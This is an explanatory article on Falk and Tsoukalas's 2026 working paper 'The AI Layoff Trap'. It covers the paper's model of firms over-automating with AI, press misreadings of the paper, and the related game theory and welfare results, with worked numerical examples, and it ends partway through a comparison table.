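# "The AI Layoff Trap": the 2026 study of how an automation race among companies could erode consumer demand

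## The study, its authors and the economics needed to follow it

*The AI Layoff Trap* is a 2026 working paper in economic theory by Brett Hemenway Falk, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor of information systems at Boston University. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a firm that replaces a worker with artificial intelligence keeps the whole saving, while other firms bear most of the resulting fall in consumer spending. Each firm therefore automates more than would be good for all firms together, and workers and owners both end up worse off. To correct this, they propose a tax on each automated task.

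The paper had been circulating for more than five months when it made news in Mexico. On 17 August 2026, in *Economistas revelan cómo la IA afectará la economía y el empleo*, published on the news site SDPnoticias, Gutierrez (2026) described a mathematical model in which companies could automate so many jobs that they destroy the demand for their own products. She attributed it to two economists from Boston University and Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Her account of the mechanism is fair, but her description of the authors is less accurate, and other outlets made larger mistakes.

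### What kind of work it is, and how it spread

Falk and Tsoukalas describe an imaginary sector of identical firms, write down what each firm would earn at every level of automation, and work out what profit-seeking firms would choose. They use no dataset and make no forecast. Their figures, such as seven competing firms or an AI system that costs 30% of a worker's wage, are only examples. They show that firms automate too much if certain conditions hold, so whether the paper applies to a real economy depends on whether those conditions hold there.

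The first version of the paper is dated 2 March 2026. RePEc, an index of economics research, announced it on 6 April in its bulletins on artificial intelligence, business economics, public economics and public finance. Padmanabhan (2026), in *AI layoffs may hurt companies too, not just workers*, covered it for the Indian magazine Business Today at the end of April and named both authors' universities correctly. Boston University's notice *The automation arms race will have huge consequences for workers* (2026) mentions coverage by ABC News Australia in early May. Falk and Tsoukalas issued the current, revised version on 3 June. RePEc lists it as a working paper, with no journal version.

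In the abstract, Falk and Tsoukalas state their policy conclusion without qualification. After listing measures that cannot eliminate the excess automation, they write: "Only a Pigouvian automation tax can." A Pigouvian tax is set equal to the harm done to others. They are more cautious in the body of the paper, where they compare six policies and attach conditions to the ranking. Two of these conditions are that displaced workers do not recover all of their lost income and that firms cannot observe one another's automation.

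On 10 June, a week after the revision, Boston University published a useful short account of the paper's claims and their limits through Business Wire, titled *New BU Research Reveals an "AI Layoff Trap" That Harms Both Workers and Firms*. The university described the paper as identifying "a structural vulnerability rather than an active crisis", and the model as "a mechanism, not a verdict". It also said that the result depends on displaced workers ending up in lower-paid work. If they moved quickly into better-paid jobs, the result would reverse and firms would automate too slowly. The university acknowledged that detecting the effect would require layoffs on a scale that has not yet occurred.

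Much of the later coverage lost these qualifications. ProPakistani's *Shocking Math Predicts AI Adoption to End All Jobs and Destroy World* (2026), published four days after the statement, also wrongly called the study peer-reviewed, meaning that independent specialists had vetted it for a journal. Feedbagel's *Wharton and BU economists warn AI-driven automation could collapse consumer capitalism*, an aggregator's summary of a British news article, made the same error. So did The Truth International's *AI study warns mass automation could trigger global economic collapse*, although it told readers that the paper was a model and not a prediction. HCAMag's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?*, a trade publication article, correctly called the study a working paper.

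"The AI Layoff Trap" contains proofs of ten numbered propositions, each showing that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions. People who call this a mathematical "proof" of economic collapse overlook that such proofs cannot establish that the assumptions describe the economy of 2026. The model also doesn't estimate how many jobs will be lost, so the figure of 120 million threatened workers in the headline of TechNews' *1.2 億勞工陷失業危機，學者示警：企業瘋搶 AI 恐引爆「裁員陷阱」* (2026) cannot have come from it. Feedbagel quoted a line about firms automating their way to "zero demand", but in the June text demand falls to a floor above zero and stays there, because some spending never depended on the sector's wages and displaced workers recover part of their income.

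The wording of "The AI Layoff Trap" is responsible for some of this. Its closing discussion describes layoffs that "sweep across industries" and firms that all see the danger while "not one of them will stop". In the next paragraph, the authors say that displacement has so far been too small to produce the pattern the model predicts. This second passage is more careful and agrees with the university's statement.

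The Wharton label probably rests on a secondary appointment held by Tsoukalas. The Wharton School's page *Gerry Tsoukalas* lists him as a Senior Fellow who teaches business analytics in the MBA programme, and his CV (2024) dates the fellowship from 2021, the year his tenured post at Boston University began. The undated profile *Gerry Tsoukalas* at the Luohan Academy, a research institute in Hangzhou, places him at Oxford's Saïd Business School and also mentions the fellowship. Judging by the University of Pennsylvania's page *Brett Hemenway Falk*, Falk works at the university but not in its business school. He is a research professor of computer and information science with a doctorate in mathematics. Neither man holds a post in an economics department, and their earlier joint work dealt with blockchains and networks. "Wharton economists" is therefore a poor description of the pair, though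 their backgrounds have no bearing on whether the algebra is right.

### The economic concepts

The argument uses a few ideas from economics and from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

An *externality* is an effect of one party's decision on others, for which that party neither pays nor is paid. For example, a household that burns damp wood gets the heat, but some of the smoke drifts into its neighbours' homes. Because the household doesn't have to compensate the neighbours, it burns more wood than it would if it did. When a firm in the model lays off a worker, the worker buys less. The firm loses a little revenue as a result, and its rivals lose the rest. The rivals' lost revenue is the *demand externality*.

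When a second bakery opens on a street and the price of bread drops, the first baker loses money, but customers save what the baker loses, so nothing is wasted. Economists call this a *pecuniary* externality, meaning one that works purely through prices. In well-functioning markets, they see no reason to tax it, as they might with other externalities. The case for an automation tax depends on whether the spending lost through layoffs is real waste or a harmless transfer like this one.

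The *marginal propensity to consume* is the share of an extra dollar of income that a person spends. Suppose a supermarket cashier would spend $90 of an extra $100, and the supermarket's owner would spend $30. Moving $100 of income from the cashier to the owner then reduces total spending by $60, even though total income stays the same. Falk and Tsoukalas use a narrower quantity, the *sector spending share*, written λ (lambda), which is the fraction of their income that workers spend on goods from the one sector in the model. A worker who spends every dollar earned, half of it in that sector, has a marginal propensity to consume of 1 and a λ of 0.5.

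A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one for each participant, from which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Driving on the right is an example, because if everyone else keeps right, no driver does better by moving to the left. Driving on the left is also an equilibrium, and which one a country has depends on its history. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the people in it.

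A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is best for a person whatever the others do. For example, seven friends at a restaurant agree to split the bill equally. Steak costs $14 more than pasta but is worth only $6 more to each of them, so nobody would order it if they paid separately. With the bill split seven ways, ordering steak adds only $2 to a diner's own share, leaving the diner $4 better off. Whatever the other six order, their meals add the same amount to the diner's share with either dish, so steak is the dominant strategy.

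If all seven follow it, each pays $14 more for a dish worth $6 more, and each is $8 worse off than if they had all eaten pasta. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which everyone has a dominant strategy and everyone would be better off if nobody followed it. (The name comes from a story about two suspects, each of whom gains by confessing, whether or not the other does.) Even if the friends foresee this and promise one another to order pasta, each will still be $4 better off by breaking the promise. Drivers choosing which side of the road to use have an easier problem, because once they have agreed, nobody wants to deviate.

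The dinner has the same structure as the paper's model. One person gets the benefit of ordering and seven share the cost, just as one firm gets the saving from a layoff and every firm in the sector shares the lost sales. But the diners have only two options, while a firm in the main version of the model can choose any *automation rate*, the share of its tasks that it gives to AI, from zero to 100%. Because the firms share the lost sales, they automate more than would be best for all of them together. The best rate can still be above zero, and some automation can benefit everyone in the model.

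A *Pigouvian tax* is a charge equal to the harm that an action does to others. It is named after the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou, who set out the idea in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). At the restaurant, the tax would be $12 per steak, the part of the extra cost that the other six diners would otherwise pay. Together with the $2 for their own share, the person who orders a steak now pays the full extra cost of $14. The friends who value it at $6 choose pasta. The tax is not a ban, so a friend who valued it at $20 would still order it, and should. The group could decide separately how to use the money, for example to pay for the taxi home. Falk and Tsoukalas follow the same rule and set their automation tax equal to the spending that a firm's automation takes from its rivals.

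The last distinction is how much of the economy an analysis includes. Suppose frost ruins a coffee harvest. A *partial equilibrium* analysis covers only the coffee market, where the price rises and people buy less. A *general equilibrium* analysis covers all markets at once and how they affect each other. Some coffee drinkers switch to tea, which raises its price. Pickers without a harvest look for other work, which pushes down wages elsewhere. Households that spend more on coffee have less left for other things. Including these effects can overturn the partial equilibrium result.

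*The AI Layoff Trap* is a partial equilibrium analysis of one sector in one period. In the baseline model, money that workers stop spending in the sector disappears, and so does the extra profit that its owners might spend. In a full economy, some of that money might return through other goods, new jobs or a lower interest rate. Falk and Tsoukalas have so far argued only informally, without proofs, for their claims about the whole economy. They give reasons in an appendix for expecting their result to hold in many such cases, and they are preparing a fuller general equilibrium treatment.

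### Automation as a matter of tasks

The model draws on the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who treat production as a collection of tasks that either people or machines can perform. A bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, reconciles accounts, chases late payers and explains the figures to the owner. New software may take over the invoices and leave the rest. In this view automation takes particular tasks away from workers, which lowers the demand for their labour, rather than simply making them more productive. But cheaper production can also raise output, and with it the demand for the tasks that people still do, and new technology can create new tasks. In *The race between man and machine* (2018) Acemoglu and Restrepo added that automation slows as it pushes wages down, because replacing the next worker then saves less money. Falk and Tsoukalas keep the division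 into tasks but drop most of the rest. In their baseline model each firm has a fixed amount of work, the wage does not change, and new jobs enter only through a single number, the *income replacement rate*, which is the fraction of lost wages that displaced workers recover from any source. They also equate tasks with workers, so a firm that automates 30% of its tasks lays off 30% of its staff. A real firm whose software took over a bookkeeper's invoices might keep the bookkeeper, in which case neither the wage nor the spending it pays for would be lost.

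## How a layoff at one firm lowers sales at every firm

*The AI Layoff Trap* treats a task and a worker as the same thing, which reduces its model to what each firm pays to have its work done and what customers spend on the result.

### What a firm saves

Each firm has L tasks, each done at the start by a different worker for a wage w. An AI system can do the same task for c, so the firm's *cost saving* is s = w − c per task. In the running example, the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.30, so the saving is 0.70. The unit is arbitrary. If 1 stands for $1,000 a week, the AI system costs $300 a week. The number of tasks per firm doesn't affect the firms' decisions, so the example can use any number. With 100 tasks at each of seven firms, the sector starts with 700 workers.

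To hand a task to AI, a firm also has to connect the system to its records, check the output and reorganise the remaining work. Falk and Tsoukalas assume that a firm starts with the tasks that are easiest to hand over, and they set the total cost of integration at (k/2)Lα². Here α is the automation rate and k, the *integration cost*, determines how steeply the total rises. Because α is squared, doubling the automation rate quadruples the total. At any automation rate, the next task costs about kα to integrate. With k = 1, the first task costs almost nothing, the 30th costs about 0.30, and the 70th costs about 0.70, which uses up the whole saving. The squared term is a standard convenience in economic models of adjustment and is not based on measurements of real AI projects.

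Putting the pieces together, a firm's total cost is

C = L(w − sα) + (k/2)Lα²

A firm that automates 30 of its 100 tasks saves 21 in wages, after paying for the AI, and spends 4.5 on integration, so its costs fall from 100 to 83.5.

### What a displaced worker stops spending

Before the layoff, a worker in the example earned 1 and spent half of it, 0.50, on the sector's goods. Afterwards she recovers 30% of her old wage through a new job, benefits or some other source. She still spends half of what she has in the sector, which now comes to 0.15. The sector has lost 0.35 of spending. This is the *demand loss per task*:

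ℓ = λ(1 − η)w = 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35

The income she loses, 0.70, equals the amount her employer saves only because the example sets two unrelated quantities, the cost of AI and the income replacement rate η, to 0.30.

The model covers only one sector, so it leaves out the worker's reduced spending in others. In the model, whoever pays her benefits and whoever receives the 0.30 that the firm now pays for AI also buy the same amount from the seven firms as before.

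The model also keeps the income replacement rate the same however many people are looking for work at once, which is implausible for mass layoffs. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a follow-up from October, replaces the fixed rate with two alternatives. One is congestion, in which displaced workers recover less income as automation spreads through the sector. The other is skill erosion, in which a firm's automation weakens its own workers' skills, so they recover less if they lose their jobs. In a sector of seven firms, one firm's automation lowers the rate only slightly under congestion, but it does so for displaced workers from all seven. Under erosion, it lowers the rate by the full amount, but only for workers the firm itself lays off. The two effects produce the same demand loss per task if every firm automates equally, but erosion produces the larger total loss if some automate more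 than others. In either case, if recovery gets harder as layoffs mount, 0.35 understates the loss from the later ones.

With a fixed rate, total spending on the sector's goods is

D = A + λwLN − ℓLNᾱ

where ᾱ is the average automation rate across the N firms. The first term, A, is *autonomous demand*, the spending that doesn't depend on the sector's wages. The second is what the sector's workers would spend if all of them kept their jobs, which is 350 in the example. The third takes away 0.35 for every automated task.

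Falk and Tsoukalas set A at 10 when they plot this example. If each firm in those plots has a workload of 1, the equivalent A for firms with 100 tasks is 1,000. Total spending before any automation is then 1,350, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from people whose incomes don't depend on the sector's wages.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| w | Wage per task | 1 |
| c | Cost of AI per task | 0.30 |
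| s | Cost saving per task | 0.70 |
| k | Integration cost | 1 |
| λ | Sector spending share | 0.5 |
| η | Income replacement rate | 0.30 |
| ℓ | Demand loss per task | 0.35 |
| N | Number of firms | 7 |
| L | Tasks per firm | 100 |
| A | Autonomous demand | 1,000 |

### How the loss spreads across the sector

In the baseline model a task yields one unit of the good whether a person or an AI system performs it. The seven firms therefore always produce 700 units between them, and they sell all of it at a single market price. That price has to be the one at which the money buyers bring to the sector exactly pays for the whole output:

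p = D/(NL)

Before automation, the price is 1,350 divided by 700, or about 1.93. Each firm sells 100 units at that price, so its revenue is D/N, or about 193.

Suppose one firm lays off one worker. Total spending falls by 0.35, which lowers the price of each of the 700 units sold by 0.0005. Each firm still sells 100 units, so its revenue falls by 0.05. The firm that made the layoff saves almost 0.70 in costs, but its six rivals save nothing and lose 0.30 in total. This 0.30 is the demand externality for one task. In general, a firm bears ℓ/N of the loss it causes, and its rivals bear the rest.

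The laid-off worker's lost spending affects all seven firms through the common price, even if she used to buy everything from her own employer.

Subtracting cost from revenue gives a firm's profit:

π = Π₀ + L(sα − ℓᾱ − (k/2)α²)

Π₀ is what the firm would earn if nobody automated, about 93 in the example. The saving depends on the firm's own automation rate, α, while the lost revenue depends on the average rate across all seven firms, ᾱ. When one firm raises its own rate, the average rises by only a seventh as much. If one firm automates 30 tasks and the others none, its costs fall by 16.5 and its revenue by 1.5, so it gains 15. Each rival is 1.5 worse off without having changed anything. If all seven automate 30 tasks, each cuts its costs by 16.5 but loses 10.5 in revenue, so each gains only 6.

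### What the accounts take for granted

The one-seventh share comes from assuming that the firms have the same tasks, costs and output, and so divide the revenue equally. A firm that made half the sector's output would receive half the revenue and bear half the loss from its own layoffs. Real industries often have a few large firms and many small ones, and by the same logic the small ones would have less reason to limit layoffs.

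In the baseline model, wages stay at 1 however many people lose their jobs, so falling pay cannot cause the slowdown in automation that Acemoglu and Restrepo expected. Falk and Tsoukalas later relax this assumption, as well as the assumption that owners spend nothing in the sector.

That second assumption is less extreme than it sounds. Economists have long held that workers spend a larger share of their income than owners do, and setting the owners' share to zero simplifies this difference. Falk and Tsoukalas also allow autonomous demand to include some spending out of profits, so owners can buy the sector's goods as long as they don't buy more when automation makes them richer.

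The model also covers only one period. All the firms choose their automation rates once, at the same time, and then sell their goods. Nobody retrains over several years, draws on savings or takes out a loan, and there is no interest rate.

The last assumption, full foresight, makes the argument harder to prove, unlike the others. Every firm knows exactly how layoffs reduce workers' total income and how that loss reduces spending in the sector, though it may not be able to see how much its rivals are automating. If firms still automate too much under these conditions, shortsightedness can't be the reason, and warning them won't help.

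The model's simplifications to one sector, one period and identical firms could understate or overstate the problem, so Falk and Tsoukalas go too far when they call them conservative in their discussion, meaning that the real problem is probably worse than the model suggests. They argue that in a larger economy, people laid off in one industry also cut their spending in every other. But a larger economy also offers more ways for spending to return. They concede that time partly eases the problem, since displaced workers recover more of their income as they retrain and new occupations appear.

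### What "lost demand" means

News reports described companies destroying consumption. In the baseline model the amount of goods that people consume never changes. The firms make 700 units at every automation rate and sell all of them. What falls is the money that buyers pay, and with it the price. The equations give these results for the running example when all seven firms automate at the same rate:

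| | No automation | 30% of tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 1,350 | 1,276.5 | 1,105 |
| Price per unit | 1.93 | 1.82 | 1.58 |
| Units sold | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Units bought by the sector's current and former workers | 181 | 152 | 67 |
| Units bought by everyone else | 519 | 548 | 633 |

Workers consume less, and at full automation they buy little more than a third of what they bought before. The goods they give up go to outside buyers, who still spend 1,000 but get more for it. Lost demand in this model therefore reduces firms' revenue, but not the amount of goods made or sold.

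The claim that over-automation is waste depends partly on how one measures the damage. Falk and Tsoukalas add up profits and workers' incomes in money, so they leave out what outside buyers gain from a lower price. In an extension where AI raises output, they acknowledge that their measure understates the gain in real consumption because each dollar buys more. The same reservation applies to the baseline, where the price falls for a different reason. On these equations alone, the lost revenue looks much like what a bakery loses when a second one opens. Calling it waste requires a reason, from outside the one-sector model, why the missing spending leaves workers or machines idle somewhere.

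In the baseline model, a falling price doesn't bring customers back. Buyers set aside a sum for the sector based on their income and spend exactly that sum at any price, so a discount doesn't draw in more money. There are also no extra units for them to buy. The economist Brian Albrecht argues that falling prices would bring customers back, and calls prices the natural brake, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, his reply to a different scenario of spiralling layoffs.

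Spending also has a floor. If the seven firms automated every task, they would still take in the 1,000 of autonomous demand (A) plus 105 from former workers, who recover 30% of their wages (η) and spend half of that in the sector (λ). Total spending would be 18% lower than at the start. That percentage depends heavily on A, which is arbitrary but must be at least 350 for the firms to cover their wages before AI arrives, because they pay 700 in wages and get only half of it back from workers' spending. With A at that minimum, full automation would cut spending from 700 to 455, or by 35%. In general, if firms can cover their wages to begin with, full automation can't reduce their revenue by a larger fraction than λ(1 − η).

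*The AI Layoff Trap* uses the phrase "zero demand" in its introduction to describe what happens "at the limit", but it does not derive this outcome in any proposition. Spending would reach zero only if firms automated every task, displaced workers recovered none of their income, and nobody outside the sector bought its goods. The baseline model rules out the last condition by requiring A, the demand from outside the sector, to be greater than zero.

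## Why each firm automates more than is good for all of them

Each firm in the running example has 100 tasks and must decide how many to hand to AI. It can go through them in order, starting with the easiest to integrate, and check whether automating the next one raises its profit. Automating any task saves the firm 0.70 but also reduces its revenue by 0.05, its one-seventh share of the 0.35 loss in demand. The integration cost rises with each task, and at the 65th it reaches about 0.65, which cancels out the rest of the saving. The firm therefore automates 65 tasks.

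In symbols, the next task adds s − ℓ/N − kα to the firm's profit, and the firm stops when this reaches zero:

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k = (0.70 − 0.05)/1 = 0.65

Now suppose that one person owned all seven firms. Sales lost at any of them would be her loss too, so she would count the whole 0.35 against each layoff and stop much earlier:

α = (s − ℓ)/k = (0.70 − 0.35)/1 = 0.35

This is the *cooperative optimum*, the rate that gives the seven firms together the highest profit. Suppose a firm goes past this rate and automates its 50th task. Doing so saves 0.70, costs 0.50 to integrate and reduces the firm's revenue by 0.05, so the firm gains 0.15. Its six rivals lose 0.30 between them, so the sector as a whole loses 0.15 even though the firm that made the decision gains.

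The *over-automation gap* is the difference between the two rates:

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k = 0.35 × (6/7)/1 = 0.30

These formulas are the core of Proposition 1 in *The AI Layoff Trap*. They apply as long as both rates lie between zero and 100%. If a formula gives a negative number, the rate is zero, and if it gives more than 100%, the rate is 100%.

The top of the last fraction, ℓ(1 − 1/N), is the demand externality, the 0.30 that each automated task takes from rivals. A larger externality widens the gap. A higher integration cost narrows it, because a firm whose costs climb steeply stops soon after passing the optimum. The cost saving does not appear at all. If the price of AI fell from 0.30 to 0.20, firms would automate 75% of their tasks and the optimum would rise to 45%, which leaves the gap at 30 percentage points. (AI that produces more per task, rather than costing less, has a different effect.)

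### How the number of firms matters

When N = 1, the two formulas are the same and there is no gap, because a monopolist bears all of the demand loss it causes. With two firms the gap in the example is 17.5 points, with seven it is 30, and with an unlimited number it approaches 35. More competition widens the gap in this model, but most of the increase comes from the first few competitors.

None of this makes a good case for monopoly. The model's monopolist sells the sector's entire output at whatever price clears the market, whereas a real one could produce less and charge more. She automates 35% of the tasks only because that is the most profitable rate, and her workers lose almost a quarter of their income.

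With very many firms, the automation rate in the example is 70%, against an optimum of 35%. Falk and Tsoukalas use these figures to illustrate that firms in competitive markets can automate at twice the efficient rate. That ratio depends on the numbers they picked. If AI cost 0.50, the rates would be 50% and 15%, a ratio of more than three. If it cost 0.10, they would be 90% and 55%, a ratio of about 1.6. The gap is 35 percentage points in all three cases, so the ratio is a poor summary of the problem. With the seven firms of the running example, the ratio is 1.86 instead of two.

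Proposition 1 also gives a threshold for the number of firms, N* = ℓ/s. If the sector has N* firms or fewer, none automates anything, because each firm's share of the lost spending is at least as large as its saving. If AI cost 0.90, for example, the saving would be only 0.10 and N* would be 3.5. With three firms, each would lose about 0.12 in revenue for every task it automated, so none would automate. With four, each would lose just under 0.09, so each would automate about 1% of its tasks, although the best rate for all four together would be zero.

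In the running example N* is only 0.5, so even a monopolist automates. With the example's values of λ and η, a market of two or more firms can avoid automation only if AI costs at least 82.5% of the wage. As AI gets cheaper, N* falls toward λ(1 − η), which can't exceed 1. Concentrated ownership therefore prevents automation altogether only when AI is hardly cheaper than people.

### Why foresight does not help

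Suppose a firm knows that its six rivals will each automate 35% of their tasks. If it also automates 35%, it earns 6.1 more than it would if nobody automated. If it automates 65% instead, it earns 10.6 more. Now suppose it knows that its rivals will each automate 65%. It then earns 2.9 less than if nobody automated if it chooses 35%, and 1.6 more if it chooses 65%. In both cases, the firm earns 4.5 more by automating 65% of its tasks than by automating 35%.

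A firm gains the same advantage from a 65% automation rate whatever its rivals do, because their layoffs reduce its revenue by an amount that its own choice cannot change. In the profit equation, the other firms' automation rates appear only in a separate, subtracted term. The 65% rate is therefore a dominant strategy, and a firm can choose it without predicting its rivals' behaviour.

A manager who understood the whole model would make the same choice. She would know that each firm would earn 4.5 more if all seven stayed at 35% than if all seven went to 65%. But holding back would cost her own firm 4.5 and give each rival only 1.5. Economic forecasts wouldn't change this comparison, and neither would a promise from her rivals to hold back, since she would still gain 4.5 by breaking her side of the bargain.

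The result depends on total spending falling in a straight line as layoffs rise. If, more realistically, displaced workers recovered less of their income as more people lost their jobs, each firm would automate somewhat less when its rivals automated more, and 65% would no longer be best in every case. Firms would still automate too much, because each would still bear only a seventh of the loss.

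### Why it is not a coordination failure

Economists have long studied economies in which everyone could be better off but nobody moves first. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, brought many such models into one framework by separating spillovers, their word for externalities, from strategic complementarity. Strategic complementarity means that when others do more, each person wants to do more too.

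They showed that spillovers alone are enough to make an equilibrium inefficient. But an economy can have several equilibria, and get stuck in a bad one, only if there is strategic complementarity. One of their examples, from the economist John Bryant, is a team whose output depends on its least hardworking member. Extra effort from one person is wasted if the others do little, so each member has a reason to work hard only if they expect the others to. The team can get stuck at low effort just because everyone expects it, and a credible announcement could change those expectations and raise effort.

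The automation model has negative spillovers, since one firm's layoffs hurt the others. It has no strategic complementarity, because a firm's best automation rate is 65% whatever its rivals do. It has only one equilibrium, so the firms have no better one to agree on. Cooper and John had already noted the general result that, with negative spillovers, everyone prefers some lower level of the action to the equilibrium level. The central claim of Proposition 1 is a special case of this. Falk and Tsoukalas add the argument that layoffs fit the pattern, and a formula for how much firms over-automate.

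The same comparison separates their model from "big push" theories of economic development, which Paul Rosenstein-Rodan proposed in 1943 and Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny formalised in 1989. In those theories, a shoe factory in a poor country may be unprofitable on its own because its potential customers earn too little. If many industries invested at once, their workers would buy one another's products and all the factories could be profitable. Firms in both models ignore how their decisions affect demand for other firms' products, which leads to too little investment in the big push theories, where investment creates demand, and too much automation in *The AI Layoff Trap*, where automation destroys it.

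Other economists have found different reasons why firms might automate too much. In a model by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, published in 2025, even a single firm automates too much because displaced workers cannot borrow while they look for new work. The reason to slow automation in that model is to protect workers. Falk and Tsoukalas's result requires at least two competing firms, but in their model profits alone are enough to justify less automation.

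Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, describe the same externality in a model of a whole economy. In their model, automation shifts income from workers, who spend everything they earn, to owners of capital, who save more. If this effect is strong enough, automation that is rational for each firm lowers sales and profits for all of them. Fornaro and Wolf call this a "paradox of productivity".

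Their model supports the mechanism but not the numbers in Proposition 1, because they assume that firms automate every task they technically can. That leaves no chosen rate of automation to compare with an optimum. In their account, the slump occurs when macroeconomic policy does not react. If the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, the same automation produces a boom.

### Who loses, and compared with what

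The headline of Boston University's statement on Business Wire described a trap that harms both workers and firms. HCAMag told employers that job cuts could leave them "collectively poorer than if they had held back". A reader could easily take this to mean that firms would be better off without AI. In the running example they would not:

| | No automation | Cooperative optimum | What firms choose |
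|---|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Profit per firm | 92.9 | 99.0 | 94.5 |
| Income of the sector's workers | 700 | 528.5 | 381.5 |
| The same, as a share of the starting level | 100% | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Price per unit | 1.93 | 1.81 | 1.70 |

(In the units that Falk and Tsoukalas use for their plots, the three profits are 0.929, 0.990 and 0.945.)

Owners would earn more if all firms held automation to 35%, the cooperative optimum. They would not gain from avoiding automation entirely, because their profits in the race are still 1.7% higher than with no automation.

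Workers also lose much more than owners. Moving from the cooperative optimum to the rate that firms choose costs the owners of all seven firms a total of 31.5, or 4.5% of their profit, and costs workers 147, or 28% of their income. Even at the cooperative optimum, where only the firms cooperate, workers would lose 171.5 compared with the starting point, more than half of their total loss of 318.5.

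If AI were somewhat more expensive, the stronger reading would be true. At a cost of 0.35 per task, firms would automate 60% of their tasks and end up with the same profit they had at the start. At 0.40, each would earn 1.4 less than if AI had never arrived. The running example is close to this break-even point, so a small change in the AI cost, which is an arbitrary number, determines whether owners as a group gain or lose from AI.

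Falk and Tsoukalas call the outcome at 65% a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that benefits no one. This is true of the two groups they count, but outside buyers gain because they pay 1.70 per unit instead of 1.81.

### How the loss grows

In the example, the first task a firm automates beyond the optimum, its 36th, lowers the combined profit of the seven firms by only about 0.01, while its 65th lowers it by 0.30. The average for the 30 excess tasks is 0.15, so the loss is 4.5 per firm. If there were twice as many excess tasks, the average harm per task would also double, making the total loss four times as large.

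This is the main content of Proposition 2, in which the lost profit equals

(NLk/2) × (gap)² = (700/2) × 0.30² = 31.5

for the whole sector. The square works in both directions. A measure that closed only half of the gap would recover three-quarters of the lost profit.

The proposition also covers a planner who cares about workers as well as owners. Suppose she gives workers' income a weight of μ (mu) and profits a weight of 1 − μ. Her preferred automation rate is

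α = (s − ℓ)/k − μℓ/(λ(1 − μ)k)

With μ at zero, she cares only about profits, and the formula gives the cooperative optimum of 35%. With μ at 0.2, a dollar of workers' income counts for a quarter as much as a dollar of profit, and she would automate 17.5% of tasks. Once μ reaches one-third, a dollar of workers' income counts for half as much, and she would not automate at all, because automating even the easiest task costs workers 0.70 and adds only 0.35 to the firms' combined profit.

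A planner who valued both groups' dollars equally would thus ban AI from the sector, even though it does the work for less than a third of the wage. This is a reason to be wary of a measure that leaves out the outside buyers. The part of Proposition 2 about profits alone is more useful, because it shows that firms automate too much even when judged by their own profits.

### The case without integration costs

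If integration costs nothing (k = 0), automating each additional task is worth as much to a firm as automating the first. A firm then automates either everything or nothing, and under the conditions in Corollary 1, the model becomes a prisoner's dilemma. For example, with ten firms, a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.60, a sector spending share of 1 and an income replacement rate of 0.20, automating a task saves 0.40 and reduces demand by 0.80, of which each firm bears 0.08.

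The table gives the change in one firm's profit per task, compared with a sector in which nobody automates:

| | The nine rivals hold back | The nine rivals automate |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm holds back** | 0 | −0.72 |
| **This firm automates** | +0.32 | −0.40 |

Automating leaves a firm 0.32 better off in either column, so all ten firms do it, and each ends up 0.40 below where it started. In this case, owners are poorer than they would be without AI. Falk and Tsoukalas point out that discussion among the firms would be "cheap talk", game theorists' term for messages that require no sacrifice to send and don't bind anyone, so all ten could agree on the problem and still automate.

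The dilemma arises only if the cost saving per task is smaller than the demand loss. Otherwise, full automation raises every firm's profit. With the running example's values for spending and income replacement, the demand loss is 35% of the wage, so AI would have to cost more than 65% of the wage. If it cost more than 95%, the seven firms wouldn't use it at all. In the running example, AI costs 30% of the wage, which is well outside this range. Without integration costs, the firms would automate everything, and each would earn 35 more than before.

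In the ten-firm table, the dilemma arises at a lower AI cost because workers spend their entire income in the sector. That could describe consumer goods as a whole, but not a single industry; a software company's employee, for example, spends very little of her pay on software. If she spent 5% of it on software and 30% of lost income were replaced, the demand loss would be 3.5% of her wage, and the dilemma would arise only if AI cost more than 96.5% of her wage. For most individual industries, the starkest version of the argument therefore applies only when AI saves firms almost nothing.

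### When AI is cheap and easy to integrate

An automation rate cannot exceed 100%, and this limits the gap. Suppose AI still costs 0.30 per task but becomes easier to integrate:

| Integration cost (k) | What firms choose | Cooperative optimum | Gap, in points | Change in profit per firm since the start | Workers' income, share of starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 35% | 30 | +1.6 | 54.5% |
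| 0.65 | 100% | 54% | 46 | +2.5 | 30% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 70% | 30 | +10 | 30% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 100% | 0 | +17.5 | 30% |

As integration gets easier, the gap first widens because firms' automation rate rises faster than the optimal rate. Once firms have automated everything, the gap narrows as the optimal rate keeps rising. When the saving is at least k + ℓ, both rates are 100% and the gap is zero. By then workers have lost 70% of their income from the sector, and owners are better off than in any other row.

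In the June revision, Falk and Tsoukalas call this case, in which AI replaces most human work, the "post-labor limit". They warn that the problem remains even when the gap closes. Firms no longer automate too much by their own standard, but the lost wages do not come back. They call the remaining failure "distributional, not allocative", meaning that it concerns who receives the income rather than how many tasks firms automate. Even a planner who gave workers some weight would choose full automation if the saving grew large enough.

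The gap is therefore a poor guide to how badly workers fare. It measures only how far profit-seeking firms depart from what would be most profitable for them as a group. In the last two rows of the table, the gap falls from 30 points to zero while workers' income does not change.

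## What better AI, more rivals, lower wages, better new jobs and owners' spending change

In the running example, firms automate 65% of their tasks, although 35% would be best for them collectively. This result assumes that an AI system produces exactly as much as a person, the sector always has seven firms, the wage stays at 1, displaced workers recover 30% of their pay, and owners spend none of their extra profit on the sector's goods. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Falk and Tsoukalas relax these assumptions one at a time and conclude that under realistic conditions none of the changes removes the over-automation gap, and that more productive AI widens it.

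Each row of the table changes one number in the running example and leaves the others alone:

| Change | What firms choose | Cooperative optimum | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
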